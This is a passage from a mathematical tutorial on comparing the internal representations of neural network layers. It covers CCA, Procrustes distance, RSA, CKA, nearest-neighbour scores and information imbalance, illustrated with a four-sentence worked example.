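correlations therefore equal 1 for any data. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, give the same count for uncentred data, with $n$ in place of $n-1$.

In the running example, two layers of width 2 and four sentences give $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, so one of the two perfect correlations between X and Y was certain whatever the coordinates were. Two BERT layers with 768 dimensions each, compared on 1,000 sentences, would have 537 forced correlations, and the average over all 768 correlations could not fall below about 0.70.

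If either cloud spans all $n-1$ dimensions, its projections include every projection of the other cloud, so all the correlations are 1. When a layer has more dimensions than there are sentences, plain CCA will therefore almost certainly give 1 for every comparison, including one with shuffled sentences.

The scores are too high even when no correlation is forced. If we pair the sentences of two clouds at random, the mean squared canonical correlation averages $d/(n-1)$, where $d$ is the width of the wider cloud and $n$ is the number of sentences. For BERT's 768 dimensions, that is 0.38 with 2,000 sentences and 0.08 with 10,000. Song and colleagues simulated two datasets of 20 dimensions each, with three true correlations between them. Even with 200 samples, ten for every dimension, they could not tell from the estimated correlations how many were real.

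Having too few samples makes the estimated directions unreliable, as well as the scores. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, prove that when the dimensions of both clouds grow in proportion to the number of samples, the estimated directions do not converge to the true ones. The error shrinks only as the number of samples per dimension rises. A researcher who wants to interpret a shared direction, for instance as tense or topic, therefore needs many more sentences than dimensions.

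Sample size may also help explain why the CCA measures did badly on small image classifiers but well on translation models. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on the classifiers, mean CCA found the right layer only 1.4% of the time, SVCCA about 10% and PWCCA 11%, while linear CKA reached 99.3%. Convolutional layers produce a very large number of values per image, whereas the translation models had much narrower layers and 75,804 token vectors.

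### Held-out sentences and regularisation

One way to address this problem is to test the directions on new sentences. We fit $w$ and $s$ on part of the sample, project the remaining sentences onto them and correlate the projections. If the clouds are unrelated, the held-out correlations will scatter around 0, however high the fitted ones were. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that correlations from the fitting data reveal little about how the solution would perform on other data. It also advises having more observations than the wider dataset has variables. That is a bare minimum, because 769 sentences would satisfy it for two BERT layers and all 768 fitted correlations would still be 1.

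The sample should also be split by grammatical pattern, so that no pattern appears in both the fitting and the held-out sentences. The originals in the syntax-twin study follow only 96 patterns. Suppose each pattern forms a tight cluster in both clouds, but the clusters are arranged quite differently. With enough dimensions, a linear map can carry any 96 cluster centres onto any other 96. It would then also fit held-out sentences that follow the same patterns, and the clouds would look more closely related than they are.

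The other reply is regularisation, which penalises directions that barely vary. The version known as canonical ridge changes the quantity that CCA maximises to

$$\frac{\langle Aw, Bs\rangle}{\sqrt{\lVert Aw\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert Bs\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert s\rVert^2}}.$$

A weak direction needs a large $w$ to produce a sizeable projection, so the penalty $\kappa$ affects it most. With $\kappa = 0$, the method reduces to CCA. Kornblith and colleagues show that as $\kappa$ grows, a suitably normalised score approaches linear CKA. They have reservations about using the method to explore networks. Choosing $\kappa$ by cross-validation is slow and makes the score depend on sample size, and a penalty that improves predictions on new data also makes it less clear what "similar" means.

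The cut in SVCCA is a cruder form of regularisation. It prevents forced correlations only if the total number of directions kept from the two clouds is at most $n-1$, which a 99% threshold doesn't guarantee. A stricter cut may discard directions the clouds share, since these need not be the ones with the most variance in each cloud. In one simulation by Song and colleagues, two strong signals were independent between the datasets and three weaker ones were correlated. Keeping five directions worked best, as the correlations came out too low with fewer and too high with more.

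### Procrustes distance: only rotation allowed

All these remedies start from a measure that forgives any stretching and then limit the damage. Procrustes distance allows no stretching at all. We centre both clouds, rotate or reflect one until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measure the remaining gap:

$$P(A,B)^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert AQ - B\rVert^2 = \lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2 - 2\lVert A^\top B\rVert_*.$$

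Here $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is the sum of all squared entries, and $\lVert A^\top B\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $A^\top B$. If $A^\top B = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best rotation is $Q = UV^\top$. When the clouds have different widths, we can add columns of zeros to the narrower one.

Procrustes distance depends on the overall size of the clouds, so researchers often scale each to $\lVert A\rVert = 1$ first. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) does this and reports the squared distance, which then ranges from 0 for clouds that match after rotation to 2 for clouds with no linear relation.

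In the running example, both clouds have squared size 20, and no rotation brings them closer together. Each sentence's positions in X and Y differ by one unit in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them is 2. The four squared distances add up to 8, which gives a scaled squared distance of $8/20 = 0.4$. Swapping the coordinates of X would put two sentences in the wrong corners and raise the scaled squared distance to 2.

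Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, place CCA and Procrustes at the two ends of a single scale. They whiten each centred cloud only partly,

$$A_\alpha = A\left(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)(A^\top A)^{-1/2}\right),$$

then find the best rotation and take the cosine between the two aligned tables, each read as one long vector.

| Setting | Size of event and voice in X | Size of event and voice in Y | Cosine |
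|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$, full whitening (CCA) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, a form of regularised CCA | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.88 |
| $\alpha = 1$, no whitening (Procrustes) | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 0.80 |

The cosine at $\alpha = 0.5$ depends on the units of the data. If we multiplied every coordinate in both layers by 10, it would fall to 0.81, while the cosines at the other two settings would not change.

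For clouds of size 1, the squared Procrustes distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle in the last row of the table, about 37 degrees here. Whether we use the distance, its square or the angle matters when we group many layers by similarity. The distance and the angle satisfy the triangle inequality, so if layer 5 is close to layer 10 and layer 10 is close to layer 15, then layers 5 and 15 can't be very far apart. The square can violate this inequality, as can 1 minus the average canonical correlation. Williams and colleagues tested $1 - \cos\theta$, which is half the squared distance, on 100,000 pairs of image networks and found violations for about 10% of them.

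*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalised clouds, Procrustes distance limits how much linear decoders (probes) trained on the two clouds can differ on average. Kornblith and colleagues also cite earlier work that aligned word vectors from different languages by rotation, as Procrustes does, and got better results than with CCA.

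Procrustes distance remains usable when a layer has more dimensions than there are sentences, and it tends to need fewer inputs than CCA. In image networks, Williams and colleagues found that measures allowing any linear map needed more inputs to give a stable value than measures allowing only rotation. But Procrustes distance can also be misleading on small samples. If two clouds have far more dimensions than points and spread evenly over them, all the sentences in each cloud are almost equally far apart. The clouds then have nearly the same shape, so a rotation can carry one almost exactly onto the other, regardless of which sentences are paired. Real layers spread much less evenly, which weakens the effect, but a small Procrustes distance between two wide layers on a few hundred sentences is still poor evidence that they agree.

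## Comparing tables of pairwise distances and similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between sentences in one cloud with the distances between the same sentences in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does the same with inner products. Neither requires rotating one cloud onto the other, as Procrustes distance does, and the clouds can have different numbers of dimensions. Unlike CCA, neither measure automatically gives a perfect score when a layer has more dimensions than there are sentences.

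### Correlating two lists of distances

RSA takes three steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of sentences in the first cloud. With $n$ sentences, this gives $n(n-1)/2$ distances.
2. Do the same in the second cloud, listing the pairs in the same order.
3. Correlate the two lists.

The four sentences of the running example form six pairs. Tied distances share the average of their ranks.

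| Pairs | What differs | Distance in X | Rank in X | Distance in Y | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two dog sentences; the two nurse sentences | voice | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The two active sentences; the two passive sentences | event | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Active dog and passive nurse; passive dog and active nurse | both | 4.47 | 5.5 | 4.47 | 5.5 |

The lists are therefore (4, 4, 2, 2, 4.47, 4.47) for X and (2, 2, 4, 4, 4.47, 4.47) for Y. Their Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, is −0.16, and their Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.50.

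In both layers, the pairs that differ in both event and voice are the farthest apart, but the layers disagree about the other four pairs. When the distances are replaced by their ranks, the step from 4 to 4.47 becomes as large as the step from 2 to 4, so the agreement about the farthest pairs has a large effect on the comparison. In actual distances, those pairs are barely farther apart than the next ones, so the disagreement outweighs the agreement.

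The gap is so wide here because there are only three distinct distances, and with more data it can nearly disappear. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which applies RSA to brain responses to scenes, repeated its analysis with Spearman in place of Pearson. The new results across brain regions correlated at 0.99 with the original results.

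### The choice of distance

Euclidean distance registers differences in the length of vectors as well as in their direction. Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, registers only direction. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the coordinates of the two vectors. The choice can change even the sign of the score:

| Distance within each cloud | Pearson between the lists | Spearman between the lists |
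|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Cosine | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | −0.50 | −0.50 |

All eight vectors in the example have the same length, so cosine distance ranks the pairs in the same order as Euclidean distance and gives the same Spearman correlation.

Correlation distance first subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates. This step depends on the choice of axes, so rotating a cloud can change the score. The effect is worst with two coordinates, where any two vectors correlate at exactly 1 or −1. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, the subtraction removes only one direction out of thousands, so correlation and cosine distance will usually be close. Still, there is little reason to prefer correlation distance for the residual stream, where the axes are close to arbitrary.

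Conventions differ between fields. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the neuroscientists who introduced RSA used correlation distance within each cloud and Spearman correlation between the resulting lists. An early study of text models by Abnar and colleagues used cosine similarity and Pearson correlation instead. Comparing BERT's first and last layers gave a score of about 0.35, while comparing the two layers within ELMo, and within another recurrent model, GoogleLM, gave scores between 0.75 and 0.80. They attribute part of the difference to BERT's twelve layers, which put its first and last layers further apart.

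### Why the distances are not independent observations

A sample of 2,000 sentences gives 1,999,000 distances, but these are not independent. Each sentence takes part in 1,999 of them, so if one sentence has an unusual vector, all of its distances are unusual together. An ordinary significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations. It would give a standard error of about 0.0007, and even a correlation of 0.002 would count as significant.

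The error can be large. Suppose the distance between sentences $i$ and $j$ is $a_i + a_j$ in one cloud and $b_i + b_j$ in the other, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend only on sentence $i$. (Squared distances come close to this if the vectors differ in length and are nearly at right angles to one another.) The correlation between the two lists of distances then equals the correlation between $a$ and $b$, which is computed from 2,000 observations. If $a$ and $b$ are unrelated, the correlation's standard error is about 0.022, or 32 times what the ordinary test assumes. The test would therefore give a significant result, positive or negative, for most pairs of unrelated clouds.

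A valid test shuffles the sentences in one cloud, recomputes the score and counts how often a shuffled pairing scores at least as high as the real one. Shuffling the individual distances would repeat the mistake, because it would separate distances that share a sentence. In the running example, 12 of the 24 ways to pair the sentences of X with those of Y give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.50, so the p-value is 0.5. An ordinary one-sided test that treats the six pairs as independent gives 0.16.

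### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing the layers of neural networks. In its linear form, it takes four steps:

1. Centre both clouds.
2. Compute the inner product of every pair of sentences, including each sentence with itself. This gives the tables $K = AA^\top$ and $L = BB^\top$, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns each. An entry is positive if two sentences lie in similar directions from the centre of the cloud, and negative if they lie in opposite ones.
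3. Multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the overlap $\langle K, L\rangle = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}$.
4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The overlap divided by $(n-1)^2$ is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the size of the vectors, so the last step is needed to keep uniform scaling from changing the score. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables (*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, 2025) and lies between 0 and 1.

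For the four sentences, the tables contain these values:

| Entries | How many | Value in X | Value in Y | Contribution to the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence with itself | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Same event, different voice | 4 | −3 | 3 | −36 |
| Different event, same voice | 4 | 3 | −3 | −36 |
| Different event, different voice | 4 | −5 | −5 | 100 |

The overlap is 128. The squared entries of each table add up to 272, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

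Most of this score comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each sentence with itself. The products of these entries are positive whichever sentences we pair, so plain CKA is above 0 even for unrelated clouds. Bias-corrected versions are meant to correct this. RSA leaves the diagonal out.

We can get the same number from tables with one row and one column per dimension. By the rules for the trace (the sum of a table's diagonal), $\langle AA^\top, BB^\top\rangle = \operatorname{tr}(AA^\top BB^\top) = \lVert A^\top B\rVert^2$, and therefore

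$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert}.$$

In the example, $A^\top B$ has 8 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries sum to $64 + 64 = 128$. In this form, the numerator is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between every column of $A$ and every column of $B$. The choice between the forms depends on which needs the smaller table. For 2,000 sentences in DeepSeek-V3, whose vectors have 7,168 dimensions, a table of sentences has 4 million entries and a table of dimensions has 51 million. For 100,000 token vectors from BERT, a table of tokens has 10 billion entries and a table of dimensions has 590,000.

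### How CKA relates to RSA

Squared distances and inner products contain the same information about a centred cloud, since

$$\lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

If we centre the rows and columns of the table of squared distances, the first two terms disappear and only $-2K$ remains. Linear CKA is therefore a form of RSA that uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables and takes the cosine between them. Distance correlation follows the same steps with unsquared distances, and its square is 0.68 for the running example. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also covers distance correlation.

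In the study of brain responses to scenes, CKA and Pearson RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region on the side of the visual cortex and lower scores to early visual areas. The researchers attribute this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

CKA depends on the sizes of the distances, not just their order. If we shrink the voice coordinate of layer X from 2 to 1.1, the distances 2, 4 and 4.47 become 2, 2.2 and 2.97. Their order is unchanged, so the Spearman score between the old layer and the new one is 1, but the CKA is 0.90.

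*From Plato to Aristotle* analyses this effect for distances in a second model that follow an increasing function $\phi$ of the distances $D_A$ in the first, plus random deviations. When both effects are small,

$$1 - \text{CKA} \approx \bigl(1 - \text{CKA}(D_A, \phi(D_A))\bigr) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the deviations and $\varsigma$ the overall spread of the distances. The first term reflects only the shape of $\phi$. Two models can thus agree on which sentences are closer together than which others and still fall short of 1.

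### Why a few directions can settle the score

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in a form that shows what determines it. We first split each cloud into its principal directions, the ones that SVCCA ranks by variance. Let $u_i$ be the list of the sentences' positions along the $i$-th principal direction of $A$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along that direction times $n-1$. Then

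$$AA^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top, \qquad BB^\top = \sum_j \mu_j\,w_jw_j^\top,$$

where $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the corresponding quantities for $B$. The overlap of $u_iu_i^\top$ with $w_jw_j^\top$ is $\langle u_i, w_j\rangle^2$, the squared correlation between the sentences' positions along the two directions. Substituting both sums into the definition of CKA gives

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\mu_j\,\langle u_i, w_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

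The mean squared canonical correlation from CCA is the same double sum without the weights, divided by the width of the narrower cloud:

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i\sum_j \langle u_i, w_j\rangle^2.$$

In layer X, voice has $\lambda = 16$ and event has $\lambda = 4$, and in layer Y these values are swapped. The numerator of CKA is $16\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 16 = 128$ and the denominator is $16^2 + 4^2 = 272$, so CKA is about 0.47. CCA weights the two perfect overlaps equally, so it is $2/2 = 1$. CKA is lower because the sizes don't match, and it falls quickly as the mismatch grows. If the larger property in each layer were ten times the size of the smaller one, instead of twice, CKA would be only 0.02, although each layer would still be an exact linear function of the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves in general that an exact match in content does not force a high linear CKA,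 because rescaling a feature or duplicating the units that carry it changes the feature's weight.

The same weights can also produce a high score when two layers have little in common. Suppose two layers with 768 dimensions share one direction, and their other 767 directions are unrelated. In each layer, the standard deviation of the sentences along the shared direction is ten times that along any other, so the variance is 100 times as large. The shared direction's weight in the double sum is then 10,000 times as large. CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}767$, or about 0.93, while the mean squared canonical correlation is about 0.001.

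The shared direction may be uninteresting. When we add the word-count coordinate from the earlier section to layer Y alone, its CKA with layer X rises from 0.47 to 0.97. Length coincides with voice in this sample because the passive sentences are longer than the active ones. The same change raises the RSA score, computed with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation, from 0.50 to 1.

Noise has the opposite effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation with $k$ dimensions to a rotated copy of it with strong noise added in many further dimensions. The noise makes each input similar only to itself, so CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $n$ inputs, even though the second representation still contains the copy. With 10 informative dimensions and 2,000 sentences, this limit is about 0.07.

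Weighting directions by variance is appropriate if high-variance directions matter more to the model. Kornblith and colleagues argue that they do, but there is some evidence against this. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used a linear map to join the lower part of one image classifier to the upper part of another, a technique known as stitching. When they limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, training it on the classification task gave better accuracy than fitting it to reproduce as much of the variance as possible. Some directions with modest variance therefore carried information that the second network needed.

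### Other kernels

A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two vectors, and we can put any valid kernel in place of the inner product in step 2 (centring the resulting tables instead of the clouds). The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is near 1 for sentences much closer together than $\sigma$ and near 0 for sentences much farther apart. A small $\sigma$ makes CKA depend mainly on close neighbours.

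Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance. In their layer-matching test on image classifiers, a fraction of 0.8 was as accurate as the linear kernel (99.3%) and 0.4 was almost as accurate, but accuracy fell to 80.6% at 0.2. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) likewise reports that a fraction of 0.4 gives results close to the linear kernel's, and uses 0.2 to study local structure. Since the wider kernels seldom change the outcome, most researchers use the linear one.

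A narrow kernel can produce a high CKA even when the nearest neighbours differ between layers. In the running example, the median distance is 4, so a fraction of 0.2 gives $\sigma = 0.8$. The kernel value is then 0.04 for nearest neighbours and practically 0 for all other pairs, so in both tables each sentence has a high similarity only to itself. CKA is 0.997, although no sentence has the same nearest neighbour in X as in Y. The diagonal alone produces this score, so a narrow kernel makes little sense without a bias correction.

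### Doubts about CKA, and the replies

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, argue that one can sometimes change the CKA between two representations drastically without much effect on what the network does. The decomposition suggests how. If we start with a large cloud that spreads evenly over 100 dimensions and move a random half of the sentences in one direction by the typical distance between two sentences, every distance within each half stays the same. But the CKA between the old and new clouds is only 0.19, because the gap between the halves dominates the new cloud.

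Csiszárik and colleagues did something similar with a trained image classifier. They took a linear map that initially changed nothing, inserted it between two of the classifier's layers, and trained it to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it while preserving the network's outputs. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 when a map of this kind joined separately trained networks of a similar type.

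One reply is that such distortions are deliberate, and ordinary training may not produce them. *POUR* (2025) defends CKA by arguing that mild stretching changes it only slightly. In the running example, stretching the voice coordinate of X by 10% gives a CKA of 0.999 with the original layer. This addresses worries about small random differences between training runs, but not the large differences in scale that CKA's critics rely on.

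Results on naturally trained networks support CKA more strongly. It matches layers well, and it also led Kornblith and colleagues to a finding they could check independently. In an image classifier with eight times the original number of layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a probe on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

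Other evidence against CKA comes from experiments in which no one tried to manipulate the score. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained a map between two different networks purely on the classification task, CKA fell as the joined network improved. Some decline was expected because training started from the best linear fit between the activations, but the fit with the higher CKA was still the less useful one. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reset single layers of trained networks to their starting weights or to new random weights. Linear CKA distinguished the two cases, but it predicted the resulting accuracy less well than two other measures that also used the networks' responses to data.

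These results count against using CKA as a stand-in for function, which it isn't defined to measure. The problem of weights is more serious because it also affects claims about geometry. *Contravariance Theory* shows that CKA reaches 1 for exactly matching representations if we first standardise the scale of the features and remove duplicates and redundant additions. That requires knowing what the features are, and we usually don't know this for a language model.

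### Reading a middling score

Two layers can have a CKA near 0.5 because they contain the same properties in different proportions or because they share only half of their structure. X and Y contain the same two properties in reversed proportions and score 0.47. Two layers that share one of two equally large directions, while their other directions are unrelated, score 0.50. Mean CCA is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. If there are enough sentences for CCA to be reliable, readers can use both measures to tell whether layers differ in what they contain or in how much weight each property has.

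Equal differences in CKA also don't mean equal differences in similarity. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to 8 degrees, 0.90 to 26 degrees and 0.50 to 60 degrees. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* therefore converts scores to angles to tell very similar models apart.

Comparing scores is safer than interpreting one alone, provided that the sentences, pooling, preprocessing and measure are the same. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared a language model with two fine-tuned versions of itself on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The version they trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original, and the version they trained on example answers scored 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task. This is good evidence that training on example answers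 rearranged the paragraphs' representations more. But we can't tell from the 0.56 alone whether that model lost distinctions between paragraphs or only changed the relative sizes of those distinctions. We also can't compare these scores with linear CKA scores from other studies, because the measure, though labelled CKA in the plot's caption, is a variant that keeps only the table entries for pairs that are near neighbours in both clouds.

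To interpret a middling score, a researcher can examine the directions one at a time. Kornblith and colleagues took each principal direction $u_i$ of one network and multiplied it by the table $BB^\top$ of a second. If the networks share a direction, the result still points along $u_i$, and its length gives the size of that direction in the second network. Image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights shared the largest directions but not most of the others. In the last layer before the output, they shared about ten directions, which is also the number of classes they had learned to tell apart.

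## Comparing nearest neighbours

RSA and CKA use every pair of sentences, including pairs that lie far apart. Other measures take only each sentence's nearest neighbours in one cloud and check whether they are also close to it in the other. These measures depend only on the order of the distances from each sentence, so moving, rotating or uniformly rescaling a cloud doesn't affect them.

### Curved clouds

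The main argument for comparing only neighbours is that a cloud may lie on a curved surface. Suppose 2,000 sentences lie at irregular intervals along a straight line in one layer, and another layer bends the line into a ring whose ends almost touch. Nearly every sentence keeps its nearest neighbours. But the sentences at the ends, once the farthest apart, are now next to each other, and linear CKA between the layers is only about 0.43.

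*Atomistic Descriptor Optimization Using Complementary Euclidean and Geodesic Distance Information* (2024), a study of atomic structures, shows that straight-line distances and distances along the surface can fundamentally disagree, and argues that there is no reason to treat either as the true one. According to *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* (2024), a study of medical data, switching distance formulas is likely to change the distances between far-apart points a great deal, while nearest neighbours change less. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, avoid CKA and SVCCA on curved clouds because they measure correspondences that a linear map can express.

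It is less certain that the layers of language models are curved enough for this to matter. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 4,096 dimensions per layer and estimated intrinsic dimensions in the tens. These estimates don't show that the clouds are curved, because a flat sheet can also have a low intrinsic dimension. However, the researchers cite earlier evidence that neural representations are usually curved.

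### Mutual nearest neighbours

The simplest neighbour measure counts how many neighbours a sentence keeps. Recent studies usually take it from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that large models converge on similar neighbourhoods for inputs with related meanings. We choose a number $k$, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each sentence $i$ in cloud $A$ and in cloud $B$, and average the share that appears in both sets:

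$$\text{MNN}_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

"Mutual" means here that the two clouds agree. It doesn't require two sentences to be among each other's nearest neighbours.

In the running example, the nearest neighbour of the active dog sentence is the active nurse sentence in layer X and the passive dog sentence in layer Y. The other three sentences follow the same pattern, so the score at $k = 1$ is 0. At $k = 2$, each sentence has the same two neighbours in both layers, in reverse order, so the score is 1.

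With larger samples, the score doesn't jump from one extreme to the other like this, but it still depends on $k$. *Back into Plato's Cave* points out that the score approaches 1 for any two clouds as $k$ approaches the sample size. The original study used $k = 10$.

### CKNNA: CKA on shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also introduced centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which computes CKA from shared neighbours alone. Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the centred tables of inner products for the two clouds. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if sentence $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of sentence $i$ in both clouds, and 0 otherwise. In the version that Shenfeld and colleagues print,

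$$\text{CKNNA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

For layers X and Y at $k = 2$, the mask $\alpha$ keeps the eight entries for pairs that differ in event or voice, but not both. Each entry is 3 in one layer and −3 in the other, so CKNNA is −1, although the mutual nearest neighbour score is 1. Each sentence has the same two nearest neighbours in both layers, but their order of similarity is reversed. At $k = 3$, every pair of different sentences counts and CKNNA rises to 0.16. Adding the diagonal gives the ordinary CKA of 0.47.

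Researchers compute CKNNA in different ways. The formula above uses the same mask in all three sums, so two clouds that share only a tenth of their neighbours score 1 if their similarities for those neighbours match exactly. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) instead writes the denominator in terms of each cloud's alignment with itself. A cloud shares all its neighbours with itself, so on that reading the same two clouds would score about 0.1. The order of the steps also varies. Shenfeld and colleagues centre the tables and then apply the mask, while *VFM-VAE* (2025), a paper on image generation, applies the mask first.

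This affects how we read the CKNNA of 0.56 between a language model and the version that Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned on example answers. If they computed the score exactly as printed, it reflects disagreement about the paragraphs that remained neighbours, not how many neighbours the model lost.

CKNNA also depends on $k$. In a test on materials data, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter* found that the score rose steadily with $k$ while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Scores computed with different values of $k$ are therefore not comparable, although the rankings may be.

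### Information imbalance

Mutual nearest neighbours treats a neighbour that slips from 10th to 11th place the same as one that moves to the far side of the cloud. Information imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced, records how far the neighbour moved. To compute it from $A$ to $B$:

1. Find the nearest neighbour of each sentence $i$ in cloud $A$, and call it $j^*(i)$.
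2. In cloud $B$, rank all the other sentences by their distance from $i$. The closest has rank 1 and the farthest has rank $n-1$.
3. Look up the rank of $j^*(i)$ in $B$.
4. Average these ranks over all sentences and multiply by $2/n$:

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^B_{i,\,j^*(i)}.$$

If $A$ contains no information about $B$, the neighbour is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n-1$. The average rank is then $n/2$, and multiplying it by $2/n$ gives an imbalance of 1. If $A$ predicts $B$ perfectly, every rank is 1 and the imbalance is $2/n$, which is close to 0 in a large sample.

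Cheng and colleagues use this factor, as does *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021). Acevedo and colleagues (2025) and Umar and Laio use $2/(n-1)$ instead, which makes the chance value $n/(n-1)$. With 2,000 sentences, that is 1.0005, so the choice doesn't matter.

The choice of factor does matter with four sentences. Each sentence's nearest neighbour in X has rank 2 in Y, and vice versa. The imbalance in both directions is $\frac{2}{4}\cdot 2 = 1$ with the factor $2/n$, and 1.33 with $2/(n-1)$. With $2/n$, a score of 1 means that neighbours in one layer predict neighbours in the other no better than chance, even though both layers contain the same two properties. The sample is also too small for a good score, since even comparing X with itself gives 0.5 with $2/n$.

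Information imbalance and mutual nearest neighbours can give very different impressions of how similar two clouds are. The syntax-twin study has 2,098 original sentences, about 22 for each grammatical pattern. Suppose two layers both group these sentences tightly by pattern, but arrange the sentences within each group in unrelated ways. A sentence's nearest neighbour in one layer is then a random member of its group in the other, with an average rank of 11. The imbalance is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect, but the mutual nearest neighbour score at $k = 10$ is only 0.48, because a sentence's 10 nearest neighbours in each layer are a random selection from the other 21 members of its group.

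Very different distributions of ranks can also have the same average. With 2,000 sentences, an imbalance of 0.3 means an average rank of 300. The ranks could be spread evenly from 1 to 600, or 70% of the sentences could keep their nearest neighbour exactly while the other 30% have a random one. Umar and Laio use a related measure that can distinguish these cases. They sort the ranks into about $\sqrt{n}$ bins and compute how far the distribution is from even. Their measure is 0 for unrelated clouds, and it would be about 1.2 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

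### Why the direction matters

Information imbalance can differ between the two directions. The standard illustration is a parabola, $y = x^2$, with many points $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. Points with nearly the same $x$ also have nearly the same $y$, so the imbalance from $x$ to $y$ is close to 0. But the nearest neighbour in $y$ of the point at $x = 0.8$ may be near $x = 0.8$ or near $x = −0.8$. About half of the nearest neighbours in $y$ have an $x$ of the opposite sign, and the imbalance from $y$ to $x$ is about 0.67.

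*Ranking the information content of distance measures* plots one direction against the other to distinguish four situations:

| $\Delta(A\to B)$ | $\Delta(B\to A)$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | the clouds are equivalent |
| near 1 | near 1 | the clouds are independent |
| near 0 | clearly higher | $A$ contains the information in $B$ |
| intermediate | about the same | each has some information that the other lacks |

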